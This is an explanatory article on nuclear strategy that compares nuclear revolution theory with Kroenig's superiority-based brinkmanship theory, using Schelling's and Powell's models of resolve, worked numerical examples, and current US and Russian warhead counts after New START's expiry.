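# Nuclear Revolution Theory and Superiority-Based Brinkmanship Theory

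## What nuclear superiority means and what the two theories claim

Nuclear revolution theory and superiority-based brinkmanship theory differ on whether having the stronger nuclear force helps a state get its way in a crisis with another nuclear-armed state. According to nuclear revolution theory, which American political scientists developed late in the Cold War, the balance of forces stops mattering once each side can destroy the other, and the outcome depends on what each side has at stake and how much risk it will bear. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig made the fullest case for superiority-based brinkmanship theory in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), arguing that the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war will run a greater risk of one and so tends to prevail.

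### Threats, retaliation and damage

Deterrence means threatening a state to keep it from doing something. When Vladimir Putin sent Russian troops into Ukraine in February 2022, he warned that anyone who tried to impede them would face consequences unprecedented in their history. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, counts this among Russia's veiled nuclear threats, and it was evidently meant to keep other countries out of the war. Compellence means threatening a state to make it do something, or stop something it has begun. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove missiles it had already started to install in Cuba. Analysts commonly think compellence is harder than deterrence, with or without nuclear weapons, partly because the target has to give way publicly.

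A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Submarines at sea, mobile missile launchers and hardened silos help provide this capability because they are hard to find or destroy, and an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them to prevent such retaliation. When two states each have this capability against the other, their situation is called mutual vulnerability, or mutual assured destruction (MAD).

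A state that dislikes this condition can try damage limitation, which means reducing the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war. One method is counterforce, or attacking the enemy's nuclear forces and their command systems rather than its cities. The other is to protect its own population with missile defences or civil defence such as shelters. In *The Revolution that Failed*, a study of American nuclear policy in the later Cold War, Green treats these as the only two ways to limit damage in an all-out war.

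### Three meanings of superiority

"Nuclear superiority" can mean having more warheads, expecting less damage in a war, or being able to disarm the rival. Officials and scholars easily switch between these meanings, and much of the argument about superiority is over which one is at issue.

In a hypothetical example, country A has 3,000 warheads and country B has 300, with 200 on land and 100 on submarines. Each country has 50 large cities, and one warhead destroys one city. A attacks B's nuclear forces first, and B fires its surviving warheads at A's cities. A then destroys B's cities with a small part of its remaining arsenal.

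| What A's first attack destroys | Warheads B can still fire | Cities A loses | Cities B loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of B's land-based warheads | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Those, and submarines carrying 80 warheads | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Everything B has | 0 | 0 | 50 |

In all three cases, A has ten times as many warheads as B. If A cannot find B's submarines, both countries would lose every city, so A's larger arsenal neither reduces the damage it would suffer nor lets it disarm B. If A can sink most of the submarines, it would suffer less than B, but B would still have a second-strike capability on any ordinary understanding of "devastating". A has a disarming edge only in the third case, where it can destroy all of B's nuclear forces. A disarming edge is a real or believed ability to destroy or block nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces before they can retaliate.

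The example leaves out uncertainty, which leaders cannot. Expected damage is an average over the ways a war might go, each weighted by its probability:

$$E[D] = \sum_i p_i d_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $d_i$ is the damage in that outcome. Suppose A has an untried method of finding submarines, with an even chance of finding all of them or none. A's expected loss is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25 cities, half of B's, though in an actual war A would lose either no cities or 50. In a leader's calculation, an unreliable ability to disarm the opponent therefore lowers expected damage.

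The order of attack also matters. If B fires all 300 warheads before A can attack the submarines, A loses its 50 cities, so an advantage based on counterforce may exist only for the side that shoots first. A country with fewer warheads could also expect less damage than its opponent if it had better submarine-hunting or better shelters.

### The balance since 1945

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. For most of the next two decades it kept a large lead in warheads and in the bombers and missiles to deliver them. The Soviet Union built up its long-range missiles in the 1960s, many of them in silos and on submarines, and by about 1970 the two countries had reached rough parity.

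Parity in numbers is a different thing from mutual vulnerability, and scholars disagree about when the superpowers reached the latter. Many put secure second-strike forces on both sides in the 1960s. Green argues that the balance stayed delicate through the following decade, with stalemate less entrenched and easier to misread than the theory of MAD allows. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s produced caps at very high numbers while Washington went on buying counterforce weapons. The world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and fell steeply in the 1990s, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally which they have since updated with estimates for the beginning of 2026:

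| Warheads, beginning of 2026 | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed strategic (long-range) | 1,796 | 1,670 |
| Deployed non-strategic (shorter-range, or "tactical") | 0 | 100 |
| In reserve or storage | 2,604 | 1,930 |
| Military stockpile | 4,400 | 3,700 |
| Total, with retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | 5,420 | 5,042 |

The American figure is more certain than the Russian one because the United States declared its stockpile, which was 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kristensen and Korda (2026) think the number is probably closer to 4,400. China is third, with about 620.

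Russia thus has some 700 more usable warheads than the United States, and the surplus comes from its roughly 1,800 non-strategic weapons, all of which it says it keeps in central storage. Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, has called the Russian lead in this category an "intolerable disadvantage". The lead is superiority in number of warheads, but it does not enable Russia to find American submarines.

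The two countries kept mutual limits on their long-range arsenals for more than five decades (Kimball, 2026, *On Nuclear Disarmament*). The last limits were set by New START, a 2010 treaty that allowed each side at most 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The deployed totals in the table are above 1,550 because they include weapons stored at bomber bases, which the treaty did not count. New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its central limits informally for another year, and Donald Trump at first called this a good idea. On the day the treaty expired, Trump wrote that experts should work on a new and modernised treaty instead. The *Cyprus Mail* interpreted this as a rejection (2026, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START deployment*), but Liang stresses that Washington never formally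 replied to Moscow (2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). On 11 February, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

Nothing binding has replaced the treaty. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Apart from the promised dialogue, the wording mostly repeats a January 2022 statement, according to *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026), which suggests that each of the three countries simply pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. None of them would have to cut anything. In the last figures that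 Washington and Moscow exchanged, from September 2022, the United States had 659 and Russia 540. The pledge would limit missiles and bombers but not the number of warheads.

### What each theory claims

Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser published the central works of nuclear revolution theory in the 1980s and in 1990. In Avey's synthesis, the theory holds that when both sides have secure second-strike forces, neither can win a nuclear war, and extra warheads do not change that. This condition is nearly impossible to escape. A threat of deliberate nuclear attack is then hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. That leaves brinkmanship, the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of coercion by steps that raise a shared risk of war until one side backs down. The side with more resolve, meaning the side willing to run a greater risk of nuclear disaster to prevail, wins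 such contests. This is usually the side defending the status quo. The theory therefore expects deterrence to work well, compellence to work badly, and major war between nuclear powers to be rare.

Kroenig accepts that crises between nuclear powers are contests in risk-taking, and that stakes matter in them. Stakes are what a state gains by prevailing and loses by backing down, apart from the harm a war would do. But Kroenig argues that the degree of devastation matters too. A war that destroys 20 cities is terrible, but one that destroys 50 is worse, so the state facing the smaller loss will accept a higher risk and, other things equal, will win more often. On this account, superiority helps with compellence as well as deterrence, and the United States has good reason to pay for the counterforce weapons and missile defences that preserve it.

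Under both theories, country A gets no leverage from its 3,000 warheads if it would lose all 50 of its cities, and the nuclear balance matters if A could disarm B completely. Shimko, Avey and colleagues (2025), in *Roundtable Review 16-33*, a discussion of James Lebovic's book against superiority, write that superiority does little to alter nuclear deterrence unless it allows a disarming first strike, and that merely being able to inflict more damage than one suffers gives no real coercive advantage. The theories disagree about the case where A would lose 20 cities and B would lose 50. A nuclear revolution theorist expects A to be about as cautious as if it faced total destruction, because hardly any dispute is worth 20 cities, while Kroenig expects A to push harder.

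Critics of the nuclear revolution don't all agree with Kroenig on this. Green, like Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), mainly disputes the claim that stalemate is easy to reach and keep. One can believe that second-strike forces are fragile and still doubt that a modest difference in expected damage wins crises.

### Leverage without an attack

If lower expected damage makes a government bolder, and its rival knows this, the rival may concede before either side moves a weapon. If lower expected damage does not make a government bolder, spending on damage limitation adds no bargaining power and may start an arms race.

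American officials are now debating a version of this question. The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), described a Pentagon strategy review that, according to NBC News, will play down damage limitation as a task for US long-range forces. Elbridge Colby, one of the two officials leading the review, said in August that since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, neither will be able to "absolutely dominate". Supporters of a larger force argue that strategic superiority makes threats to use tactical weapons believable, because a rival outmatched at the higher levels of escalation has no good reply. Their argument is similar to Kroenig's, though not identical, and both assume that the nuclear balance matters even while both sides remain vulnerable.

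The stakes rise if a state believes it can disarm its rival. Suppose both governments believed, rightly or wrongly, that artificial intelligence could find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher from sensor data. The state with the better system might hope that this belief alone would win it concessions. Its rival might concede, or it might refuse, scatter its forces and make them ready to launch at shorter notice. Neither theory's central claim about risk-taking is enough to predict which would happen.

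### What evidence can bear on the dispute

The available evidence is indirect because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war. Green counts only two conventional wars between such states and a handful of nuclear crises. Even the long peace is weak evidence for the nuclear revolution, since the Cold War's two-bloc order, later American dominance and economic interdependence could each also explain it.

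Formal models treat a crisis as a game in which each side's pay-offs and information are specified. They can show whether a theory's conclusion follows from its assumptions, though not that leaders reason as the players in the game do. Checking the logic is useful here because the claim that the side with less to lose runs more risk may fail once the other side anticipates it, even though it sounds obvious.

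Statistical studies compare many crises or threats to see whether the stronger side won more often. They usually count warheads because no dataset records the damage that a leader expected, so they test only the closest available approximation of Kroenig's claim. A selection effect can also distort their results, because states choose which crises to enter. If weaker states confront stronger ones only when they care intensely about the issue, the recorded crises will be full of determined weak states, and superiority will look less useful than it is. Maria Rost Rublee, a reviewer in the roundtable on Lebovic's book, thinks the urge to quantify has led much of this literature astray.

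Case histories give better evidence of what leaders feared and why they backed down, but a single crisis rarely shows which explanation is right. For example, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had more warheads than the Soviet Union and also far stronger conventional forces around Cuba. Writers often cite the crisis as among the best evidence that nuclear superiority is valuable. Lebovic uses it to argue the opposite, but Matthew Fuhrmann, who is sympathetic to Lebovic, doubts that his chapter on the crisis proves the point.

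Leaders' private beliefs and weapons programmes offer another way to test the theories. Green's central puzzle is why the superpowers, especially the United States, spent heavily on advantages that are worthless according to nuclear revolution theory. The theory's defenders reply that they were saying what states should do, and that military organisations and hawkish factions pushed policy in the opposite direction. This evidence can show that governments believed superiority would benefit them, but not that it did.

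China's nuclear build-up and Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine help test the two theories because both theories predate them, although the archives that would reveal leaders' motives are closed. Wargames can simulate situations that have not occurred, including a crisis in which one side believes it can disarm the other. However, the players are seldom heads of government and lose nothing if they misjudge the risk.

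## The argument that resolve and stakes decide nuclear crises

Nuclear revolution theory starts from the problem that, between mutually vulnerable states, a threat of all-out nuclear war is a threat of suicide. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, calls this the credibility problem and sees much of nuclear deterrence theory as an effort to solve it. Either side would back down if it were sure the other would carry out its threat, since the damage would outweigh anything in dispute. But both sides can make the same threat, so one might expect the two arsenals to cancel each other out. A theory of nuclear coercion has to explain where the pressure comes from and why one side ever gives in before the other.

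### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling (1980) gave the standard answer in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, and developed it in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A leader who would never choose nuclear war can still make one more likely. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, because the threatener only partly controls the final decision. War might start through a false alarm, a mechanical failure, a panicking officer or a misreading of the other side's intentions. These are all more likely in a crisis, when both sides put their forces on alert and each worries that the other will strike first. A country that starts a crisis therefore raises the risk of war even if its opponent would never choose to fight one.

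Schelling's simplest illustration is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. Rocking the boat is a much more persuasive threat, but only because the boat might tip over. For the same reason, a government can't raise the risk of war by announcing that it has gone from 2% to 7%. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as committing more troops, widening the area of fighting or introducing a new kind of weapon.

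This gives limited war a purpose besides winning battles. Sending an armoured column towards West Berlin might accomplish nothing militarily, since Soviet and East German forces surrounded the city, but it would confront Moscow with the risk of a much bigger war. Schelling made a similar argument in a memo to John F. Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of July 1961. According to Gavin in *Book Review Roundtable*, a retrospective on Robert Jervis's 1989 book about the nuclear revolution, Schelling argued that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy" and that destroying the target was incidental. Gavin points out that Soviet commanders might have mistaken a nuclear signal for the start of a general war, and that a president who foresaw this would have had reason either to strike massively first or not to strike at all.

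The risk also has to be the right size, especially for compellence. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if a certain number comes up. Its owner can't stop it until the enemy complies. If the daily chance is too high, the box will probably go off before the enemy has time to comply. But a 1% risk each week comes to about 9.6% over ten weeks, which is frightening but leaves the enemy time to give way.

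Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery further down, where nobody can tell exactly how dangerous the next step is. In *Arms and Influence*, he describes two climbers tied together near a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, and the one who can bear less risk will ask to stop. Schelling called this a competition in risk-taking. A crisis that ends peacefully doesn't make the danger less believable, because the two sides may have been lucky.

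### How much risk a state will run

Schelling's account explains how both sides can exert pressure. To explain who gives in, one needs a way to measure resolve, and Powell calculates the largest risk that a state would run from three quantities:

- $w$, what the state gains if it prevails
- $s$, what it loses if it submits
- $d$, what it loses if the crisis ends in nuclear disaster

Disaster is worse than submission, so $d$ is larger than $s$. Suppose the state can prevail by running a risk $r$ of disaster. Its expected payoff is then $w(1-r) - dr$, whereas submitting gives it $-s$. It will run the risk as long as

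$$w(1-r) - dr \ge -s$$

Rearranging gives $r(w+d) \le w+s$, so the largest risk it will accept is

$$R = \frac{w+s}{w+d}$$

With $w = 5$, $s = 10$ and $d = 1{,}000$, $R$ is 15/1,005, or about 1.5%. If the same state had more to lose by submitting, with $s = 40$, $R$ would be 45/1,005, or about 4.5%. The units don't matter, because multiplying all three by the same number leaves $R$ unchanged.

When disaster is this much worse than anything else, $R$ is close to $(w+s)/d$, so tripling the combined stakes from 15 to 45 roughly triples the risk that the state will accept. The claim that stakes decide crises rests mathematically on this relationship. Two states that would suffer equally in a war can still differ greatly in resolve because they care about different things. Kroenig's argument for superiority depends on the fact that $R$ also rises as $d$ falls.

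### A crisis as an auction

In Powell's model, the chance that a crisis gets out of control rises the longer it lasts, and each side decides only when to quit. Suppose A would hold on until the risk reached 3% and B until it reached 2%. If nothing has gone wrong when the risk reaches 2%, B quits and A prevails, and both have run a 2% risk. Powell compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays the second-highest bid. Here, a bid is the risk of disaster a state will accept. Barry Nalebuff showed in 1986 that the speed at which danger builds up does not affect the total risk, because states quit sooner in a faster-moving crisis.

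If B knows that A is more resolute, it has no reason to bid at all, because it would lose anyway and run some risk of nuclear war in the meantime. So B gives way at the start, or never makes the challenge, and there is no crisis. This holds even if neither side knows exactly how resolute the other is, as long as both know which is more resolute. In this model, crises happen only when the balance of resolve is unclear and each side thinks the other may well back down. As the crisis goes on, each learns its opponent is tougher than it had thought, until one decides the danger is no longer worth it.

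Even then, states usually stop well short of their limits. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%. Its resolve is the most risk it would accept for certain victory, but in a real crisis a little more risk only makes the other side somewhat more likely to quit.

The more resolute side therefore does not always win. A state's bid depends on its own resolve, how tough it believes its opponent to be, and how tough its opponent believes it to be. A state with slightly less resolve but a more fearsome reputation may outbid its rival. The model also implies a selection effect, since the crises that historians can study are mostly those in which the balance of resolve was hard to judge.

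Powell made some large simplifications to get these results. A crisis can end only in victory for one side or in disaster, so compromise is impossible, and neither side can change how fast the risk grows. Powell thought the second simplification might matter for the old argument about escalation dominance, the idea that a state benefits from being stronger at each level of fighting. A state that expected to win a limited war would presumably want to keep it limited, so it would try to reduce the risk of losing control while its opponent tried to increase it. Powell left that possibility to future work, and it is one way military advantage could matter again without any change in the stakes.

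### Why Jervis and Waltz dismiss superiority

In *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979), Jervis argued against analysts who wanted the United States to have a wide range of limited nuclear options. They thought that threatening to destroy Soviet cities was not credible as a response to anything less than an attack on American ones. Jervis replied that they had misunderstood deterrence. He argued that under mutual vulnerability, fear of devastation makes deterrence fairly easy, and only an ability to disarm the opponent could remove that fear.

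Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), argued that a country wins a war if it ends up better off than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid the fighting, even if it is worse off than before the war. Britain and France won the Second World War in this sense, since giving in to the Nazis would have been worse. An all-out nuclear war, however, would leave any country worse off than making concessions would have. In Powell's notation, $d$ is larger than $s$ for both sides, regardless of which has more weapons.

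Jervis criticized a secret 1972 White House memorandum that defined sufficient forces as those that would let the United States emerge from a nuclear war in discernibly better shape than the Soviet Union. He called this thinking "remarkably apolitical" because it compared the two countries' losses with each other rather than with what they were fighting over. If the less damaged side would still bitterly regret the war, it is hard to see why being less damaged should make its threats more believable.

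This argument is convincing for deliberate war, but brinkmanship involves running small risks of war, and $d$ still affects that calculation when it is larger than $s$. To conclude that superiority is useless, Jervis must also claim that differences in damage between two devastated countries are too small or too uncertain to change what leaders will risk. There are decent reasons to believe this. The destruction could come within hours, and Jervis doubted that anyone could know whether a society would ever recover. Both sides can also raise the risk, whatever the balance of forces. But this is a claim about how leaders think, and the logic of risk-taking doesn't establish it.

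Waltz reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. He argued that if neither side can be confident of disarming the other, comparing the sizes of their forces is pointless, because a modest force that survives an attack deters as well as a large one. In his view, a world of many nuclear powers would make major war practically impossible, so the spread of nuclear weapons might be a good thing. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, published in The National Interest, criticised this argument as a rationalist fallacy.

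A confrontation between a superpower and a small nuclear state best supports this view. The United States could destroy such a country many times over. But if it tried to overthrow the government, the government would be fighting for survival, while American interests would usually be much less than vital. Powell concludes that the balance of resolve would clearly favour the smaller state, and that the United States would generally be deterred. The smaller state needs to threaten very little retaliation to produce this result. Powell cites an estimate that one 20-kiloton bomb on a sparsely populated city without civil defence would kill 40,000 people and injure as many again. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote that a decision that led to the loss of even one city to one bomb would be a catastrophic blunder.

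### The advantage of defending the status quo

Jervis and Waltz expect a defender to care more about keeping what it has than a challenger cares about taking it. Suppose both sides have $w = 5$ and $d = 1{,}000$, but the defender would lose 40 by submitting and the challenger only 10. Their resolve is then 4.5% and 1.5%, as in the example above. If both sides know that the defender cares more, the challenger does not make a challenge. Jervis adds that the possibility of escalation makes it dangerous to use a local military advantage against a defender with deep interests at stake.

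Timing also helps the defender. Schelling compared deterrence to parking a car across a road, which leaves the other driver to decide whether to crash. To make a car already blocking the road move, the approaching driver has to arrange a collision that will happen unless it does. This is much harder, and it usually means starting to impose risk or pain before the other side has done anything new.

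Jervis derived predictions from this reasoning in his 1989 book, which Nina Tannenwald quotes in the retrospective that Gavin introduced. If the theory is right, the superpowers will stay at peace, crises will be rare, and neither side will press its advantages to the limit. The status quo will be fairly easy to maintain, and political outcomes will have little to do with the nuclear balance or even the conventional one.

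The record of India and Pakistan fits only some of these predictions. Tannenwald reports that some scholars think Pakistan has provoked India more often since it acquired nuclear weapons in 1998, hoping to change the status quo in Kashmir, while others reply that it has gained nothing it wanted. The status quo has held, but crises have not been rare. Such crises surprised Jervis less than they would have surprised Waltz. States that find their situation intolerable may challenge it even when the odds are poor, and Jervis did not expect strongly dissatisfied countries to match the stability of the Soviet-American relationship.

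Another difficulty is that both sides may think they are defending the status quo. Jervis noted that wars have broken out between countries that each mainly wanted to keep what they had, because one country's security measures can threaten another. If both sides see themselves as defenders, both have a high $s$, and it is unclear which has more resolve. Under Powell's model, the crisis would then be unusually dangerous rather than an easy win for the defender.

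Jervis also admitted that superiority could matter if people believed it did. Many American planners thought extra weapons had no military use but wanted them anyway, in case Soviet leaders took American inferiority as a sign of weakness. Jervis thought such arguments were self-perpetuating, which may be a fair criticism. But in a contest over who will back down, a mistaken belief about the balance could affect the outcome as much as a correct one.

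### Whether crises slip out of control

Schelling's argument depends on a risk that no one fully controls. The classic example was July 1914, when, on a popular reading, mobilisation timetables dragged Europe's statesmen into a war that none of them had chosen. The historian Marc Trachtenberg attacked this reading at the end of the Cold War. As Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023) summarise in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, he found very little evidence that events had run out of control. In his account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to keep the peace after weeks of stressful negotiation and let matters take their course. Trachtenberg called this an "abdication of control" and complained that the theory of inadvertent war rested to an extraordinary degree on one misread episode. Other scholars have disputed his account of 1914.

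Trachtenberg's own findings on the Cuban missile crisis, however, support Schelling's argument. As Powell reports them, senior American officials believed that nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side, accepted some risk of it, and manipulated that risk to put pressure on Moscow. Brinkmanship works only if leaders fear losing control, and in 1962 they evidently did. When Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union, he remarked that there is "always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word".

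In other such incidents, Soviet forces shot down a second U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and American warning systems produced several false alarms. None led to war. Pauly and McDermott, in the 2023 article that Hymans's roundtable discussed, argue that this exposes a flaw in Schelling's theory. An accident doesn't launch a nuclear war unless someone has built a doomsday machine. After the plane comes down, a leader still has to decide how to respond, and a rational leader would not choose mutual destruction. Powell had seen the problem in 1985, arguing that if both sides' forces were invulnerable and their leaders rational, nothing would be left to chance. The later auction model avoids the difficulty by assuming that risk grows with time.

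### Leaders' temperaments

Pauly and McDermott think the missing risk comes from the people making the decision. Accidents are dangerous because a leader may overreact to them. A leader may also lose self-control when humiliated or provoked, or fail to control subordinates and allies, whose actions the other side then mistakes for ones the leader ordered. People differ greatly in how well they manage anger and fear, and a leader can never be certain what a rival is feeling. So a nuclear threat can be somewhat credible even though carrying it out would be irrational and both leaders keep the power to choose.

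This repairs Schelling's theory but weakens its predictions. If temperament matters this much, two leaders of the same country facing the same stakes could run very different risks, and we could not predict who will back down just from knowing what a dispute is worth to each side. Pauly and McDermott draw their theory from psychological research and do not measure how often emotion has decided a crisis, so the size of the effect is unknown. The theory also does not obviously support the claim that nuclear superiority matters, because a leader acting in anger is probably not carefully comparing how many cities each side would expect to lose.

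### Whether leaders compete in risk or avoid it

Richard Betts, whose *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987) is a comprehensive study of nuclear crises, described Schelling's approach as "risk-maximizing" but found that leaders were mostly very reluctant to run risks. Trachtenberg also thought that brinkmanship required statesmen to be eager to outbid each other. Powell answers that both misunderstood the model. A state in a crisis faces a series of terrible choices, and may hate raising the risk but hate backing down even more. Its reluctance is therefore not evidence against brinkmanship. A state in the auction also typically bids far less than its full resolve.

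That reply is right about the model, but it makes the model harder to test. If caution and boldness both fit the model, its remaining prediction is that the more resolute side tends to win, and observers often judge which side was more resolute by who won. To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to assess the stakes before considering the result.

Some evidence also suggests that leaders enter crises without meaning to bid at all. Jervis cites a finding by Alexander George and Richard Smoke that challengers almost always believed they could calculate and control the risks of their actions. A government that thinks it controls the danger is not consciously offering to run a higher risk than its opponent, though it may end up doing so later. Jervis also observed that the superpowers had not behaved like reckless teenagers playing chicken, though he said it was common to model them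 as players in that game. In their crises, each made concessions to stay away from the brink. As more evidence came out about the Cuban crisis, Jervis increasingly thought that it looked like a compromise, an outcome Powell's auction doesn't allow, rather than an American victory.

Joshua Rovner, writing in the roundtable that Hymans and colleagues published, goes further and suggests that threats that leave something to chance may produce neither leverage nor escalation. Pauly and McDermott agree in principle with many of the reasons for doubt but think the net effect is still unclear. If Rovner is right, superiority might still be useless between states that can destroy each other, but nuclear revolution theory would need another explanation of why one side gives way.

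## The argument that superiority raises the risk a state will accept

Kroenig starts from Schelling's competition in risk-taking and adds that a stronger nuclear force can raise a state's resolve by reducing the harm it expects from a nuclear war. He offered this as the missing mechanism linking superiority to victory in crises in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), and developed it in his 2018 book as superiority-brinkmanship synthesis theory.

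The theory has admirers in the American military. The book features prominently on the Air Force chief of staff's reading list, and Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* treats its inclusion as validation at the highest levels of the service. The debate continues in the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026), which re-examines four crises that advocates of superiority cite as proof.

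### From less damage to more leverage

Kroenig defines superiority as an expectation of suffering less than the opponent in a nuclear war. In a debate with three critics in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019), he explained why having a larger arsenal than a rival should have this effect. The state with the larger arsenal has more warheads to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, and the rival usually has fewer to begin with. The rival must also use some warheads on the larger force's silos and bases, which leaves fewer for cities. This last reason holds only if the rival aims at weapons first. A government that only wanted to retaliate would have no reason to fire at silos, particularly ones the other side had already emptied.

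A state that expects less damage should therefore outlast its opponent in a crisis, unless the opponent foresees this and gives way first. Arms Control Wonk's *The Logic of Nuclear Superiority* (2018) explains that Kroenig sees superiority as a way to avoid fighting. He claims that the superior side will tend to hold out longer, other things being equal, but not that it always wins or stops worrying about nuclear war.

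Kroenig illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, they crash. The standard game gives no reason to expect one driver to swerve before the other, but Kroenig makes the cars different sizes and expects the driver of the smaller one to swerve first, even though a crash would be bad for both. He used the same comparison in an interview with Weiner, in *Rethinking U.S. Nuclear Strategy*, saying that the United States chooses to drive "a Hummer and not a Prius" because it may have to play chicken on behalf of any of dozens of allies.

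T. Negeen Pegahi of the US Naval War College asked why the driver of the larger car would more readily risk death just to leave a "smaller posthumous bill at the auto shop". Kroenig answered that millions of people would survive even the most catastrophic nuclear war. The larger car should therefore make its driver bolder if the driver might survive a crash, but not if both drivers would certainly die.

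Kroenig simulated nuclear attacks on the United States by Russia, China and North Korea to show that the size of the arsenals affects the damage. He counted the warheads that would arrive, the cities they would hit and the people affected. He estimated that a Russian retaliatory attack would destroy 12 American cities. This attack presumably follows an American first strike, and Americans would fare worse if Russia fired first. Pegahi points out that Kroenig's casualty figures are the whole populations of the cities struck, rather than predictions of how many people would be killed or wounded.

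Some of Kroenig's other choices also affect the results. He assumed that North Korea had no warheads able to reach the United States, but Fuhrmann (2025) thought that its missiles probably could. The simulations cover only all-out exchanges, which Fitzsimmons (2018), in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy (Book Review)*, considers the least likely kind of nuclear war. Kroenig answers that a limited war always carries some risk of becoming all-out, so the damage a state expects from an all-out war still affects how boldly it acts in a limited one.

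### How much avoided damage is worth

Powell supplied a way to put numbers on the link between damage and resolve when he studied missile defence. Suppose a state could avoid a share $e$ of the damage $d$ that it would otherwise suffer. If it gains $w$ by prevailing and loses $s$ by submitting, the largest risk it will run rises from $(w+s)/(w+d)$ to

$$R(e) = \frac{w+s}{w+(1-e)d}$$

Powell calls this effective resolve, because the state behaves as though it were more resolute even though its stakes have not changed. With $w = 5$, $s = 10$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the results are:

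| Share of damage avoided ($e$) | Damage remaining | Effective resolve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100% |

Halving the damage a state would suffer in a nuclear war only doubles its resolve, which starts low. Most of the gain comes when the state can block nearly all the damage. If it can block 99%, the remaining damage would be as bad as submitting, so the state would be as willing to fight a nuclear war as to give in. It could then credibly threaten a deliberate attack and would no longer need brinkmanship.

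The formula also shows why Kroenig thinks superiority is especially valuable to the United States, which promises to defend more than thirty allies, often against a rival that cares more about the territory in dispute. Suppose the United States would lose 10 by submitting and its rival would lose 40, with $w$ and $d$ as before. Their resolve is then 1.5% and 4.5%. Superiority could in principle make up for weaker interests, but in this example the United States would need enough of it to avoid about 67% of the damage just to match its rival's resolve.

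Missile defences can intercept warheads no matter which side fired first, whereas counterforce works much better for the side that fires first. Brinkmanship works through the danger of losing control, so a state practising it can't count on firing first. Suppose an American counterforce attack would avoid 90% of the damage if it came first but only 10% if it came second, and that each side is equally likely to fire first if a crisis gets out of control. The average value of $e$ is then 0.5, and effective resolve is 3% rather than 14%.

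A state can also gain an advantage by making its rival more vulnerable, which raises the rival's $d$. Fitzsimmons reports that Kroenig's ideal American posture would make the United States as invulnerable as possible to its nuclear rivals and those rivals as vulnerable as possible. Fitzsimmons notes that applying this to Russia would depart sharply from decades of American strategy, even though Kroenig claims to be explaining the logic of that strategy.

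### How damage grows with the number of warheads

So far $e$ has been a share of the damage, not of the warheads. Cutting the number of incoming warheads by three-quarters cuts the damage by three-quarters only if each warhead does the same amount. Suppose A would face 500 warheads in a war and B would face 2,000, with the same stakes as before. The table compares two assumptions about damage. Under the first, every warhead does one unit. Under the second, damage rises evenly to 1,000 units at 300 warheads and then stops rising, because there is little left to destroy.

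| How damage grows | Warheads A faces | Warheads B faces | A's resolve | B's resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per warhead | 500 | 2,000 | 3% | 0.75% |
| Levels off at 300 warheads | 500 | 2,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Levels off at 300 warheads | 5 | 2,000 | 69% | 1.5% |

In the first row, A will accept four times as much risk as B, as Kroenig's theory predicts. In the second, the same forces give A no advantage, and stakes alone decide the crisis, as Jervis and Waltz expect. Both results come from the same formula, so the two theories can agree completely about brinkmanship and still disagree about superiority. In the third row, A has destroyed or blocked nearly everything B could fire, and both theories give A an advantage.

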